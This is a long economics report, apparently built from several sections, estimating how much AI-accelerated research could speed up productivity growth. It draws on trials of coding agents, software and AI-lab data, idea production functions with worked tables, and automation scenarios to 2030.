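There are also signs of a bottleneck. The researchers with free access used AI more than the control group for cleaning data (34% versus 25%), for analysis (42% versus 35%) and for checking whether results survive different assumptions (39% versus 28%). But when the team asked researchers without coding agents what held them back, 56% named getting data and 49% named writing, compared with 34% for cleaning data and coding. Of the researchers given Claude Code, 55% said it made coding faster or easier, and only 6% said it gave them more time to think or write. The team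 suspects that the tool contributed to this pattern, because people are more likely to ask a command-line program for code than to ask it to find a dataset or draft a discussion.

If coding is the bottleneck for only some researchers, they should gain the most. Among participants who had spent more time on coding than on writing before the trial, those with free access produced 23.6% more papers. This fits the bottleneck explanation, but the team hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and unplanned comparisons often show differences by chance.

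In the trial, three more hours of use a day over six months was associated with starting about one extra project, according to Leiphone's *Anthropic 最新研究* (2026). Free access raised use by about 0.9 hours a day, so it led to about 0.3 extra projects per person. If those 0.3 projects were a 14% increase, researchers in the control group started about two projects each.

The 248 early adopters show why randomisation matters. They started 24% more projects than the control group and submitted or posted 27% more papers, and their papers scored higher on quality. Without the trial, someone might have taken that 27% as the effect of AI. The team thinks productive researchers were quicker to adopt the tools. The early adopters also used AI for a wider range of tasks, so AI may have caused part of the difference, but nobody can tell how much. An earlier survey by the same team, Anthropic's *Coding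 agents in the social sciences* (2026), found that users of coding agents posted about 75% more working papers than their peers but did not submit more papers to journals.

MIT Sloan paid for the trial and Anthropic supplied the accounts. Massenkoff works at Anthropic, and Wilmers took a paid position there during the study. Those ties would be more worrying if the trial had found a large benefit.

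### Software development

Software is a good test of the ladder because programmers leave a record at almost every stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined GitHub's records with data on each developer's AI use and compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had not.

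Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity, measured in commits (saved changes to a program), by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. For agents that work alongside the programmer, IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) and 20% more releases.

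Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four major app marketplaces, but the gain disappeared at the last stage, where total use did not increase. Total use may be too strict a test, because people have limited time for apps, and a better app could replace a worse one without changing the total.

The paper also estimates the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which corresponds to θ = −3. This implies a stronger bottleneck than the θ of −1 that Benjamin Jones found for science. The new estimate is also more relevant here, because it comes from differences in the use of AI, while Jones's came from differences among people. If θ is −3 and machines account for a third of costs, unlimited machine intelligence would make research at most 1.7 times as fast, compared with 2.25 times if θ is −1.

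If software commits have risen 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold, and σ is 0.25, then even unlimited coding would raise releases only 33% above their original level unless the rest of the work also sped up. With σ at 0.5, the limit would be 56%.

It is too early to treat either limit as permanent, because firms have had little time to reorganise testing and review around the new tools.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines experiments on an older generation of AI tools at three software-developing companies. The companies gave a random subset of their 4,867 developers an assistant that suggested code. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. The estimate is below the 40% rise in commits that Demirer and colleagues found for tools of this kind, but the interval includes 40%.

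### AI laboratories

AI companies have the strongest models, and most of their research happens on computers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour by mid-August 2026. Its researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since counting began in January 2025, though they also had more computing power. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress would probably not increase as fast as these measures.

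OpenAI also estimated how often its agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both easier and harder tasks, but the agents still needed a lot of steering. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

If agents succeed at half of their tasks, the work shrinks by less than half, because someone has to check which tasks they got right. Suppose ten tasks would take people three hours each. If checking takes half an hour per task and people redo every failure from scratch, the work takes 20 hours instead of 30, which is 1.5 times as fast. People can often rescue a failed attempt, which would make the gain larger. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers hand over. If they trust the agents with harder tasks, the rate could fall even as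 the agents improve.

High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, which it expects to become the main bottlenecks. Computing power may matter more as other limits ease.

None of these figures measures how fast the models themselves improve, which would be much closer to η. Even that measure would have to be compared with progress without AI. If progress gets harder as technology advances, a laboratory needs more and more research to keep a steady pace, and AI may be supplying the extra research.

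### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Pure mathematics has no laboratory work to wait for, and a computer can check a proof. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) notes that AI models are now solving long-standing problems in the field. In one case, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry. OpenAI has also published results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including advances in cryptography and complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs.

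These are discoveries that hold up, not hours saved or projects started. They also fit Jones's model, in which η has no limit once AI can do every task in a field. η seems very unlikely to be as low as 1.25, or even 2, in the parts of mathematics where AI has had these successes.

Still, we can't calculate η from a list of successes. We would also need to know how many problems the AI companies tried, how many problems of similar importance mathematicians would have solved in the same months without AI, and how much the work cost. Cost matters because η compares progress for a given research budget. A company that spends far more on a problem than any mathematics department could afford would make faster progress even at η = 1.

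Famous open problems are also unusual because mathematicians have already agreed on the question and on what would count as an answer. Schwartz describes a harder case, in which he and Claude built a set of tools for exact calculations and Claude then found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first the connections were often correct but of little scientific interest, and Schwartz needed experts in each field to steer the work towards questions that mattered.

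Economics results are quicker and easier to check than those in most fields because many economics journals publish the data and code behind their articles. In experimental fields, checking a result can mean repeating the experiment. Even in economics, though, checking takes work. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports that AI reran the calculations from 4,452 sets of data and code and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Some of these may be trivial, but someone has to look at each one to find out.

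The mathematical results are also still far from affecting income or health. Disproving a conjecture in discrete geometry, for example, may not make any product better or cheaper.

### A checklist for claimed speed-ups

Four checks help to turn a claimed speed-up into an estimate of η:

- **Control group.** Find out whether chance decided who got the AI. If people chose it themselves, the comparison may mostly reflect who they are. If the control group could get the same tool elsewhere, ask how many did, because the measured difference will understate what the tool does for its users.
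- **Output measured.** Locate the measure on the ladder. A speed-up of one task needs weighting by that task's share of the research budget, as in Jones's formula, before it says anything about the whole field. A count of papers needs a check on whether their findings hold up.
- **Who reports it.** Records of finished work are better than people's estimates of their own speed. It also matters whether the seller of the tool paid for the study, chose the participants or decided which results to publish.
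- **Length of follow-up.** Compare it with the usual time from the start of a project to the output in question. Six months may be enough to count new software releases, but it is too short for most academic papers and far too short for new drugs.

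## Converting faster research into productivity growth

Once we have an estimate of η for the research behind an economy's technology, we need to work out how much higher TFP will be in ten or thirty years. Because of fishing out, doubling the speed of research doubles TFP growth only for a time, but TFP stays higher than it would otherwise have been.

The idea production function describes this process:

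Ȧ/A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

S is again research effort and β the fishing-out parameter, and TFP now serves as the measure of technology, A. TFP growth stays constant only if S^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. If research effort grows at the rate g_S, steady TFP growth is therefore

g = λ · g_S / β

With λ = 1 and β = 3, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep TFP growing by 1% a year. Once TFP has doubled, each 1% gain takes eight times as much research as it did at the start, because 2³ = 8.

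### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known estimates of β come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (working paper 2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020). They measured research effort as the number of highly educated workers that US spending on R&D and similar investments could hire. This number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has fallen by a little less than half. Research productivity, or TFP growth per unit of research effort, has therefore fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

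To get β, they divided the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology improves. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year and TFP rose by about 1.5% a year, which gives a β of 3.4 for the whole economy. Charles Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) rounds this to 3. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), which he wrote with Fernald, used a different period, in which research effort grew by 4.2% a year and the stock of ideas by 1.61%, implying a β of 2.6.

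Bloom and colleagues found very different values in individual fields. Where the table gives a range, they tried more than one measure.

| What improves | β |
|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 3.4 |
| Density of computer chips | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Cotton yields | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Size, value or productivity of listed firms | 0.9 to 1.8 |

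The value for chips is low because chip density grew so quickly, by about 35% a year. Doubling density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but research productivity fell by only 0.2% for each 1% improvement in density. The figures for firms are weaker evidence about technology, because a firm can increase its sales or market value by taking customers from a rival.

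### The path after a one-off speed-up

Suppose AI raises research speed by the multiple η overnight and then stops improving. Research effort goes on growing as before. (A later section deals with research effort that keeps compounding because AI itself keeps getting better.) Let x be the ratio of TFP to what it would have been without AI. Growth jumps from g to ηg, but the additional technology makes further research harder, so after a while growth is only ηg · x^(−β). The ratio x therefore grows at the rate

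ẋ/x = g · (η · x^(−β) − 1)

It stops growing when x^β = η. In the long run, TFP is higher by the factor η^(1/β) but grows at g again, so the gain is a level effect.

The path in between is easier to find by writing u for x^β. The equation then becomes u̇ = βg(η − u), so u closes the gap to η at the constant rate βg. Since u starts at 1, it equals η − (η − 1)e^(−βgt) after t years, and the log gain in TFP is

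ln x = (1/β) · ln[η − (η − 1)e^(−βgt)]

The next table applies this formula with g = 1%, β = 3 and η = 2.

| Years after the speed-up | TFP growth | TFP above its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 13% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 17% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 26% |

Growth is halfway back to its old rate after about 14 years, which agrees with Charles Jones's calculation for the same values. Assuming instead that growth stays one percentage point higher would give a gain of 11% after ten years, which is close, and 35% after thirty years, which is about double the correct figure.

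Larger speed-ups run into the same limit. If η is 1.25, as in the chemistry laboratory, TFP is 2% above its old path after ten years and eventually 8% above it. If η is 10, which Benjamin Jones would call transformative, TFP is 49% above that path after ten years but never gets much beyond twice its level.

The example assumes that research effort keeps growing by 3% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the current growth of global research effort at less than 5% a year, and Charles Jones expects it to slow because the share of people who work as researchers cannot rise forever. The growth rate of research effort has a large effect on productivity growth but little effect on the gain from AI. If research effort stopped growing, the same doubling of research speed would put TFP 7% above its old path after ten years, 14% after thirty and eventually the same 26% as in the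 example.

### How much the answer depends on β

With g = 1% and η = 2, different values of β give these gains in TFP:

| β | After 10 years | After 30 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 33% | 32 times as high |
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 100% |
| 2 | 9% | 20% | 41% |
| 3 | 8% | 17% | 26% |
| 5 | 7% | 12% | 15% |
| 7 | 6% | 9% | 10% |

A rough value of β is good enough for a ten-year estimate, but an estimate for the very long run depends almost entirely on β. Agrawal and colleagues use an equation in which β is zero, so in their model a speed-up raises growth permanently.

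The economy-wide β of 3 can be badly wrong for a single field. If computer chip research had doubled in speed while density was growing by 35% a year, chips would have been nearly eight times as dense after ten years as they would otherwise have been. The same doubling in corn research would have raised yields by about 7% after ten years, using a β of 7.2 and the corresponding growth rate of 1.4% a year.

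The estimates of about 3 for β assume that λ is 1, but the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ is really 0.5, for example because laboratories often duplicate each other's work, β is about 1.5. An AI that doubled the rate of progress would then eventually raise TFP by 59% rather than 26%. But an AI that let each laboratory do the work of two would also double the duplication. Progress would speed up only 1.41-fold, and TFP would again eventually rise by 26%. Benjamin Jones's model estimates how much research a budget buys, so 26% is the safer figure to combine with his η.

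### Whether growth has slowed for another reason

Bloom and colleagues infer from research effort and productivity growth that ideas have become harder to find, but they don't observe ideas directly. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses patents to measure ideas and separately tests the link from research effort to ideas and the link from ideas to productivity growth. It matches patents to census records for all US firms from 1977 to 2021.

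On their evidence, patents per dollar of R&D rose, so research has not become less productive at generating patents. When a firm increased its R&D spending by 10%, it received about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.7% more by the 2010s. The relationship between a firm's patents and its productivity growth held steady. But the part of productivity growth not explained by patents fell.

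Fort and colleagues also object to how β is estimated. If researchers can choose a different β for each period and industry, they can fit any gap between research effort and growth, even one caused by regulation, weaker competition or something else outside the laboratory. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

This changes what to expect from AI. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a large supply of AI researchers is exactly what growth needs. If the obstacle lies elsewhere, more researchers may not remove it. Even given the new findings, doubling the flow of ideas should help if patents still raise productivity as much as they used to, and with β near zero the benefit would not fade.

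But patents cover only some ideas, and a firm's own growth doesn't include what other firms gain by copying it. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that weaker spillovers between firms could explain some of the lost growth. In that case, a β estimated from TFP has an advantage over one estimated from patents, because it includes everything that affects how research turns into productivity growth. It would be misleading only if whatever slowed growth would have done so regardless of how much research people did.

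Fort and colleagues also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that average research productivity falls as the profession expands and takes in people less suited to it. Effective research effort would then have grown more slowly than the spending figures indicate. If it grew by 2% a year while TFP grew by 1.5%, β would be about 1.3. In that case, doubling research speed would eventually raise TFP by 68%, but still by only 9% in the first decade.

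A β of 3 is a reasonable central value, but a careful long-run estimate should also give the result for 1.

### Research's share of growth, delays and borders

Only part of TFP growth comes from research. Charles Jones divides the 2% annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s into 0.5 points from education, 0.2 from a larger share of people in work and 1.3 from TFP. Of the 1.3 points, he attributes 0.3 to better use of people and resources, chiefly because less discrimination let more women and Black Americans into jobs that suited them. He stresses that this figure is very uncertain. The remaining 1.0 point comes from ideas, the part that AI could speed up. Using 1.3% for g in the worked example would raise the ten-year gain from 8% to 10%.

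His figures are also in a different unit from official TFP. He measures technology by how much it adds to the effectiveness of labour, so a 1% improvement eventually raises income per person by 1%, once firms have bought the extra equipment that it makes worthwhile. If labour earns two-thirds of income, that is a 0.67% rise in TFP as the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures it. His 1.3% a year then becomes 0.87%, close to the Bureau's 0.9%. If g is his 1.0%, the 8% gain in the example corresponds to a gain of about 5% in official TFP. One must not then add the extra investment to the 8%, because that figure already includes it. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the extra investment is what turns the smaller gain into the larger one. (The conversion affects β as well. A β of 3.4 for official TFP is about 2.3 in his unit, which is within the range of the table.)

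Much useful work never appears in R&D statistics. Charles Jones suggests that the effort of starting a new firm should arguably count as research. If AI doubled the speed of formal research but half of all improvements came from outside it, overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast, and the ten-year gain would be 4%.

Discoveries also take time to reach production, and the delay varies too much for one figure to fit every field. Fort and colleagues found that firms with faster growth in patents also had faster growth in sales per worker over the same five years, so the inventing firm seems to benefit fairly soon. We can't infer from this how long its competitors take to catch up.

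In the formula, a delay of L years moves the whole path L years later. In the worked example, a three-year delay reduces the ten-year gain from 8% to 6%, and a seven-year delay reduces it to 3%.

The speed-up itself will also be gradual. If η rises steadily from 1 to 2 over ten years, as laboratories adopt AI and the tools improve, the gain in year ten is 4%. Adding the three-year delay reduces it to 2%. After thirty years, the gain is 14%, compared with 17% if everything had happened at once. Slow adoption and slow development therefore remove about three-quarters of the gain in the first decade but less than a fifth over thirty years.

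Charles Jones and Tonetti's model of gradual automation also starts slowly, although it covers automation outside research too. According to Agrawal and colleagues, output in that model is only 4% above its old path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. An overnight doubling of research speed would give gains of 13% and 19% over the same periods.

Countries also benefit from ideas developed abroad. Charles Jones notes that nobody believes Luxembourg or Singapore grows only because of what its own researchers invent. Suppose half of a country's new technology comes from abroad. If AI doubles research speed at home but not elsewhere, the country's technology initially improves 1.5 times as fast, and the ten-year gain is again 4%. A country that does no research could still gain from faster research elsewhere. For AI tools that laboratories everywhere can buy, it makes more sense to estimate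 η for the whole world than for one country.

Foreign research also makes β harder to estimate, because it isn't clear how much German, Japanese or Chinese research to count as an input to American growth. If the relevant research effort has grown by 6% a year, rather than the 4.3% that Bloom and colleagues measured in the United States, β is closer to 4 than to 3.

### An earlier estimate from spending on computers

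Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used a different approach and got a much more optimistic result. They started from AI research's heavy reliance on computers. In the long run, the number of scientists can grow only about as fast as the population, but a growing economy can keep buying more computers. If research comes to depend more on computers, its inputs grow faster and technology improves faster. In their model, this raises the long-run growth rate of productivity, not just its level.

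One study used data on 151 AI models, published between 2012 and 2021, for classifying images or detecting objects in them. It estimated how performance depended on computing power and on the research team's skill, which was inferred from its members' publications. The estimates imply that a laboratory doing this kind of work should spend 29% to 44% of its budget on computing. Most fields of American science and engineering spend less than 20% of their budgets on equipment.

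They calculated that productivity would grow by 2.1% to 2.4% a year if all US research became as dependent on capital as these two tasks. That is 1.7 to 2 times the average of 1.2% between 1948 and 2021. The estimate depends on which task is used. Data on image classification alone give 1.6% to 1.8%, and data on object detection give 3.1% to 3.9%.

The calculation also depends on an optimistic value for the fishing-out parameter. In this report's notation, Besiroglu and colleagues set β to 0.5, and steady growth in their model is

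g = (κ + λ) · n / (β − κ)

where n is population growth and κ is the percentage by which research progress rises when research capital rises by 1%. Suppose capital's share of research spending goes from 10% to 35%, and λ stays at 0.4, the value they use. With β = 0.5, growth becomes 2.2 times as fast. With β = 3, it becomes 1.5 times as fast.

Even that smaller increase assumes that computers become more important without scientists becoming less so. If κ rises only as much as λ falls, growth with β = 3 rises by just 4%. (Going from 1% a year to 1.04% would be hard to notice.)

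Later studies also cast doubt on how easily computers can replace researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1, which fitted their data well. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for AI and human effort in software, and Fort and colleagues cite recent papers that treat research labour and research capital as complements. With an elasticity below 1, computing's share of the budget would shrink, which weakens the mechanism. Computer vision also had unusually good data to learn from. Besiroglu and colleagues expected other important fields to invest in similar data, but such data can be expensive where each observation needs an experiment.

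The estimate is best read as a scenario in which research in other fields comes to resemble computer vision research, and ideas get harder to find, but only slowly.

### Whether AI could change β itself

The calculations so far treat β as a fixed property of the world, but it may partly reflect the limits of human researchers. Many new ideas combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas. Doubling the number of ideas from 100 to 200, for example, raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. On this view, many discoveries remain, but researchers struggle to find the few good combinations, especially when the ideas come from distant fields. An AI that has read the literature of every field might find them more easily, which would lower β.

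Suppose β falls from 3 to 2 while research effort keeps growing by 3% a year. Steady TFP growth then rises from 1% to 1.5%, so this is a growth effect, but it builds up very slowly. With η unchanged, TFP would be 0.5% above its old path after ten years, 4% after thirty and 11% after fifty. If AI also doubled research speed, the gains would be 10%, 27% and 44%, compared with 8%, 17% and 21% if research speed doubled but β stayed at 3.

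Evidence is mixed on whether AI leads researchers towards more distant ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. Much of the threefold difference is probably due to which scientists chose to adopt AI. The narrowing fits a worry that researchers will concentrate on areas with plenty of data, where AI works best. But Hill and Stein found that after the release of the protein-structure system AlphaFold2, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures.

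Firms may also avoid distant combinations even when AI makes them easier. *Bridging Distant Ideas* models radical inventions as riskier than incremental ones but more profitable if they succeed. In its model, AI leads firms to attempt more radical inventions when the level of automation is low. Past a certain level, competitors innovate so quickly that no invention stays profitable for long, and firms return to safer projects. Growth can still rise because innovations arrive more often, but it can fall if firms shift to safer projects fast enough.

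Some historical evidence suggests that β can change within a field. Bloom and colleagues found that cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then much less productive. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. A new method or field may make discoveries easier for a decade or so before the usual decline sets in.

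For the economy as a whole, the case for a lower β is weaker. The estimate of about 3 covers a period in which scientists opened up new fields, including semiconductors and gene editing, and research productivity fell anyway. To lower β, AI would have to open up new fields faster than scientists did in that period. If it does, the effect will take a long time to show up in TFP data, because a difference of 0.5% after ten years is smaller than the ordinary year-to-year variation in TFP growth.

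## Letting wages, investment and spending adjust

If β is 3, doubling the speed of research raises TFP by about 8% after ten years. That figure leaves out how the rest of the economy responds. As productivity rises, investment and wages rise too, and spending patterns change. The extra investment makes the gain in income larger, while the change in spending usually makes it smaller.

### More capital for each worker

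Economists often write output as

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where A is TFP, K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income, which is about a third. If TFP rises by 8%, existing machines and buildings produce 8% more, so their owners earn a higher return. Investors then build more of them until the return falls back to normal, which happens when capital has grown by the same percentage as output. In the long run, output per worker rises by the TFP gain raised to the power 1/(1 − α). With α at a third the power is 1.5, so 8% becomes about 12%.

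Anyone who starts from Charles Jones's figures, which already include the extra investment, should stop at 8%.

Capital takes a long time to build up. Suppose people invest a constant share of income, capital wears out at 5% a year, the population grows by 1% a year and income per person by 2%. Capital then closes only about 5% of the remaining gap to its long-run level each year, and rising TFP keeps widening that gap. In the example, output is about 9% higher after ten years, 22% higher after thirty, and eventually 41% higher, after TFP has risen by the full 26%.

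How workers and owners of capital split the gain depends on how fast capital can grow. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains that in standard models workers eventually receive the whole gain, because firms can always build more machines. Before 2030 machines will be scarcer, so their owners will keep part of the gain as a higher return.

Automation can also raise capital's share, α. If it rose from a third to a half, the power would be 2, and an 8% gain in TFP would eventually raise output per worker by 17%. But investors can build too much. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) warns that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify the technology companies' $1 trillion of spending on AI.

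### Pay, chips and electricity

Higher wages across the economy don't necessarily slow research. If AI raises all wages by 12% and research budgets keep their share of GDP, the budgets rise by 12% as well. Laboratories can then employ as many researchers as before and, if equipment prices stay the same, buy 12% more equipment.

A given budget buys less research when researchers' pay rises faster than everyone else's. Suppose companies want to spend 20% more on researchers, but the number of qualified people can grow by only 5% in the next few years. Pay then rises by about 14%, and most of the extra money goes to higher pay rather than more research.

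AI can raise people's wages even as it takes over part of their work. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training radiologists. Charles Jones points out that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and automating it can make the others more valuable.

Something similar may be happening to the people who supervise AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers there now put more weight on judgement and autonomy and less on technical expertise. If laboratories elsewhere do the same, researchers with good judgement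 could become expensive.

Chips and electricity may cost more too, because every other industry will want them at the same time. If the price of AI doubled, the gain from automating all non-physical work would halve in statistics but fall only from 3.3-fold to 2.7-fold in chemistry. Electricity prices alone matter less. If electricity is a tenth of the cost of running AI, doubling the price of electricity makes AI 10% more expensive.

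### Spending shifts towards slow sectors

An example economy has two sectors of equal size, and σ is 0.5. Productivity grows by 10% a year in one sector and 1% in the other, which is roughly what would happen if research became ten times as fast for half the economy and ideas did not get harder to find.

As the fast sector's products get cheaper, its share of spending shrinks. After t years it is

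s = 1 / (1 + e^(0.045t))

The 0.045 is the nine-point gap in growth multiplied by 1 − σ. Overall growth is 1% plus 9% times s.

| Years | Fast sector's share of spending | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 39% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 29% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.1% |

After fifty years, the fast sector is about 148 times as productive as at the start, but the whole economy is only 5.4 times as productive. If growth had stayed at 5.5%, the economy would have been 15.6 times as productive.

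The Baumol effect matters much less for moderate speed-ups. If the fast sector grew by 2% a year instead of 10%, overall growth would start at 1.5% and still be 1.44% after fifty years. One can therefore ignore the effect when estimating the gains from doubling research speed, but not when forecasting growth of 10% a year.

Computers are an example of this effect, and of how an industry can escape it for a while. The share of US business income going to owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, as firms found new uses for computers. It has since fallen to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti, even though computing power has increased enormously.

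The limits within research add to this, creating Benjamin Jones's double bottleneck. With θ = −1, making machines ten times better speeds up research only 1.7-fold if they account for a third of its budget. If this research serves half the economy and had been raising productivity by 1% a year, overall productivity growth rises from 1% to 1.35% a year.

Some adjustments also weaken the bottlenecks. With σ = 0.5, doubling productivity in half the sectors raises output by 37% if workers and capital can move to the slower sectors, compared with 33% if they stay where they are.

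How easily people can move between tasks matters far more when automation is extensive. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines did cognitive work worth a third of GDP without limit, and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by less than 20% with σ at 0.3. This assumes that the people who used to do the work stay idle. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the output of those tasks would rise by half and GDP by almost 80%.

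### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also built a full model in which automation, investment and research all affect one another, and set its parameters from US history. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, partly because a review of many studies found that the measure of how easily capital replaces labour in the economy averages about 0.3. Those estimates include the effect of firms switching tasks to machines, so σ between tasks should be lower still.

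One of their results is that automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so on the day of the switch it saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. They write this as

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of TFP growth. In US private business between 1950 and 2023, TFP grew 1.2% a year. The baseline was about −0.1%, the capital share averaged 0.35, and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

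No official statistics show how many tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one by different dates. By its estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that need the most labour first.

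They then asked how much TFP would have grown if machines had improved as they did but firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. At least 87% of the growth, or 1.0 percentage point a year, would have disappeared. That is about half of the growth in income per person, which may be why *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their talk, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation.

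They call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and the result depends on it. If firms automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people instead of 3.6, and automation would explain very little of past growth.

For the future, they assume that research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy. Firms that automate production therefore automate research too, and the gains fund more machines and more research. Their idea production function has λ = 1 and β = 3, as in the worked example.

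In the version that continues historical patterns, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. This gain was 19% in the January 2026 draft and about 15% in a talk Jones gave in May, so the exact figure is unsettled but has stayed small. It makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them for good.

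The second version assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, or 13% in the May update. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks. The next section examines the condition that determines whether growth keeps rising. But this version begins with growth of 4.2% around 2020, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are too early even if the rest of the economy comes to resemble the computer industry.

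### Objections to the pace of automation

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past growth but notes that nothing in it is specific to AI. He suggests several changes:

- **Research on bottlenecks.** In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In reality, companies have strong incentives to work on the tasks that hold them back.
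- **AI that improves AI.** The model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that speeds up further AI research.
- **Digital workers.** If companies can create AI workers by investing in them, the slow growth of the human workforce may matter less.
- **Shared tasks.** People and machines often do a task together. Better machines could then make people more productive at the bottlenecks, instead of only replacing them elsewhere.
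- **Changing parameters.** AI could lower β, or raise λ by helping researchers choose better experiments.

Directed research seems the most important of these. Solving a bottleneck is very valuable, so spending should flow towards it. The computer industry's experience only partly supports this. The industry has improved its machines extraordinarily quickly, yet they took over only 4.2% of its remaining human tasks each year. Digital workers would help less if the bottlenecks were physical, because an additional AI programmer can't rewire a house. Coey also acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

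Another objection is that the historical data stop between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems could learn a wide range of tasks. If general-purpose robots could do ordinary physical work as well as people by about 2030, the old rate of roughly 2% a year would be a poor guide. The value of σ would hardly matter either, because people would have few essential tasks left. Energy or raw materials might then limit growth instead.

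Jones and Tonetti have much slower progress in mind. Their examples of work that people may still do for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night and running a kindergarten classroom. Most of the disagreement about growth is therefore about how soon machines can do such work, and at what price.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Charles Jones and their colleagues treat the pace of automation as an assumption. Their model, published by Anthropic, covers the years to 2030. A user chooses how many cognitive tasks AI can affect, how widely firms use it, how much it saves on each task, how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how many new tasks it creates. σ is 0.5.

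In the modest scenario reported in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI does 4% of tasks across the economy by 2030. GDP is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, and AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3% higher. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, unemployment stays within its historical range in scenarios where growth is up to about twice its normal rate.

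In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI and is growing by 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than without AI. Wages in other jobs are 34% higher because those jobs now limit output.

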